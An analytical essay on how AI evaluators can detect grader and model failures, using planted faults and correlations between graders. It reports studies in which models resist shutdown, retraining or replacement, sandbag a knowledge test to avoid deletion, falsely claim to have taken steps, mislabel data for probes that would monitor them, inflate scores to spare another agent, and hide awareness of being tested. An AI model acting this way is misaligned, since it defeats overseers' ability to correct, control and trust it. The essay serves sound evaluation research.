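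Nuclear regulators, like AI evaluators, have to judge disasters that have rarely or never happened. But the NRC can use physics to calculate what would happen if a new reactor lost its coolant. AI evaluators have no comparable theory of when a model will resist human control, so they depend more on near-misses, such as the Mythos 5 attack in July 2026. Safety engineers in other industries already treat near-misses as early warnings. But a near-miss inside a company helps outside evaluators only if the company notices it and tells them.

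### What evaluators can do that bank supervisors can't

Researchers can deliberately build faulty AI models to test whether an auditing tool finds the fault. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a particular country. Some of the models readily disclose their hidden behaviour, which a model good at hiding its aims presumably wouldn't do. The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so a tool that finds a planted fault may miss the same fault if it arises in another way.

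Second opinions are also easier to get. The Oil Spill Commission had to ask Chevron to test Halliburton's cement, but anyone can pay to use a rival developer's model or download an open-weight one. Hossain and colleagues found that errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one.

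When the researchers added five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones, the number of effectively independent votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The panel's accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, and a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3 per cent. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time when choosing between two answers, so many of their errors were probably close to random. A stronger open-weight model would be more useful, but its mistakes might be more like those of the leading models.

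After a disaster, investigators can read an engineer's emails but can't see what she noticed and never wrote down. With AI, evaluators can partly detect what a model notices but doesn't write, and can do so before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic used a newer method that turns a model's internal activity into words, and found signs 16 per cent of the time that the model recognised a test, though it never wrote this. The method is itself a model that can make mistakes, so evaluators need to test it on planted cases too.

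Evaluators can also log everything a model writes and does, and they need both records. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 15 models in simulated jobs where serving the user meant letting themselves be shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. The models resisted in 26 per cent of 6,944 trials. In 35 per cent of those cases the model promised to take the required step but never did, and in another 9 per cent it claimed to have taken a step it hadn't.

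The researchers caught many of these cases by applying fixed rules to the log of the model's actions, without using another AI model. But when a model assessed itself, the rules flagged only about a quarter of the cases in which it secretly biased the assessment, because it could submit a slanted report through the expected tool.

### Planting 200 faults

Suppose an evaluator hides 200 known faults among many more clean records. Two graders, one from the company that built the tested model and one from a rival, separately review all the records. The clean records are necessary because a grader could catch all 200 faults by flagging everything.

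| | Rival grader catches | Rival grader misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-developer grader catches | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| Same-developer grader misses | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The same-developer grader misses 10 per cent of the faults and the rival misses 15 per cent. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 1.5 per cent, or three faults. They actually both miss 15, which is 7.5 per cent. The correlation between their misses is

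(0.075 − 0.10 × 0.15) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.56,

which happens to match the average that Hossain and colleagues found for GPT, Claude and Grok.

The evaluator now knows that it would have noticed 185 of these faults, so its judgment is largely independent for faults of this kind. The rival grader adds little. It caught only five of the 20 faults that the same-developer grader missed, while an equally accurate grader with unrelated errors would have caught 17. Replacing the same-developer grader with the rival would be a mistake on this evidence, because the evaluator would miss 30 faults instead of 20.

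The estimate of what the rival adds is rough because it rests on only 20 faults. The rival's true catch rate for faults that the first grader misses could plausibly be from 11 to 47 per cent. With 2,000 planted faults and the same proportions, the range would narrow to about 20 to 31 per cent.

The table doesn't show whether either grader favours its own developer. To find out, the evaluator could plant the same faults in records from the rival's model and see whether each grader misses more of them in its own developer's records.

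Real faults may also differ from the planted ones. Suppose four-fifths of real faults resemble the planted ones, and both graders miss 7.5 per cent of these. The other fifth are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and both graders miss 60 per cent of those. Both would then miss 18 per cent of all real faults, more than twice the rate in the test. The evaluator can't learn how large the unfamiliar group is by planting more faults of the familiar kind. It could learn some of what it is missing by collecting faults found in other ways, such as through users' complaints, and checking how many the graders would have caught.

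The same-developer grader may also have recognised that it was being tested. Suppose it misses 5 per cent of faults when it suspects a test and 25 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in three-quarters of the records with planted faults, it would miss 10 per cent of those faults, as in the table. In real use, if it never suspected a test, it would miss 25 per cent.

To check for this, the evaluator could insert faults into genuine records and search the grader's reasoning or internal activity for signs of suspicion. If the grader misses more faults when those signs are absent, the 10 per cent is probably too low. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a blatant fault may be easier to catch and more likely to look planted.

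The test also poorly predicts how well a model will monitor itself, because models are most lenient towards actions they have just taken.

### Whether a grader can have a stake

Boeing had a financial interest in how the FAA judged MCAS. An AI grader earns nothing from its verdicts, so an evaluator may be able to measure and correct its inherited errors without worrying about financial incentives. But the grader also lacks the incentives that can keep a human checker honest. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that banking, aviation and medicine made their checks work by relying on "a person with something to lose". Fear of losing their place in the scheme probably kept Gujarat's auditors honest, and that fear would have no obvious equivalent for a grader with no salary or licence to lose.

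Some experiments suggest that a model's errors can depend on the consequences for the model. Zhang and colleagues asked models to label transcripts that would be used to train a probe to detect deception. The models mislabelled deceptive transcripts 21 per cent of the time when the probe would monitor the models themselves, and 7 per cent when it would monitor another AI model or a human employee. Models also deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 per cent of trials when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence.

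Self-interest doesn't explain all the resistance. The models resisted at least as often when a cost cut would remove an ordinary tool (64 per cent of trials) as when it would remove the model (51 per cent). *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a related effect in graders, which inflated another AI agent's score when a low score would lead to its shutdown. They did much the same for a human employee who would be fired over a low score. This looks more like reluctance to cause harm than loyalty to other AI models, but the resulting score would still be false.

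Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is sceptical of larger claims about AI self-preservation. A common argument holds that a model with almost any goal will resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Thorstad replies that a model may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that some may favour shutting down. He also examines an experiment in which three of 13 models usually avoided shutdown to finish a list of maths problems. Telling the models to allow shutdown almost eliminated the behaviour in two of the three, and in a later study, clearer instructions eliminated it in the models tested.

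Zhang and colleagues partly answer his objection by covering many more situations. They also found that resistance varied widely between models, from 4 per cent of trials for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, their scenarios were simulated, and most models ran each one only twice. The results also do not show that a model would resist shutdown when the consequences were catastrophic, which is Thorstad's main concern. An evaluator has the more modest concern that a grader may make more errors when the result affects it. Three times as many errors would matter whether the grader wants to survive or is imitating a character who does.

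A grader could also serve its developer's interests. *AuditBench* shows that researchers can train a hidden loyalty into a model, and a developer might do so by accident, for example by rewarding a model for favourable reviews of the company's products. An evaluator can test for this by showing a grader the same record with and without a note that a bad verdict would delay its developer's next release. Nobody could have run the same test on Boeing's engineers by having them assess MCAS again without the Southwest contract.
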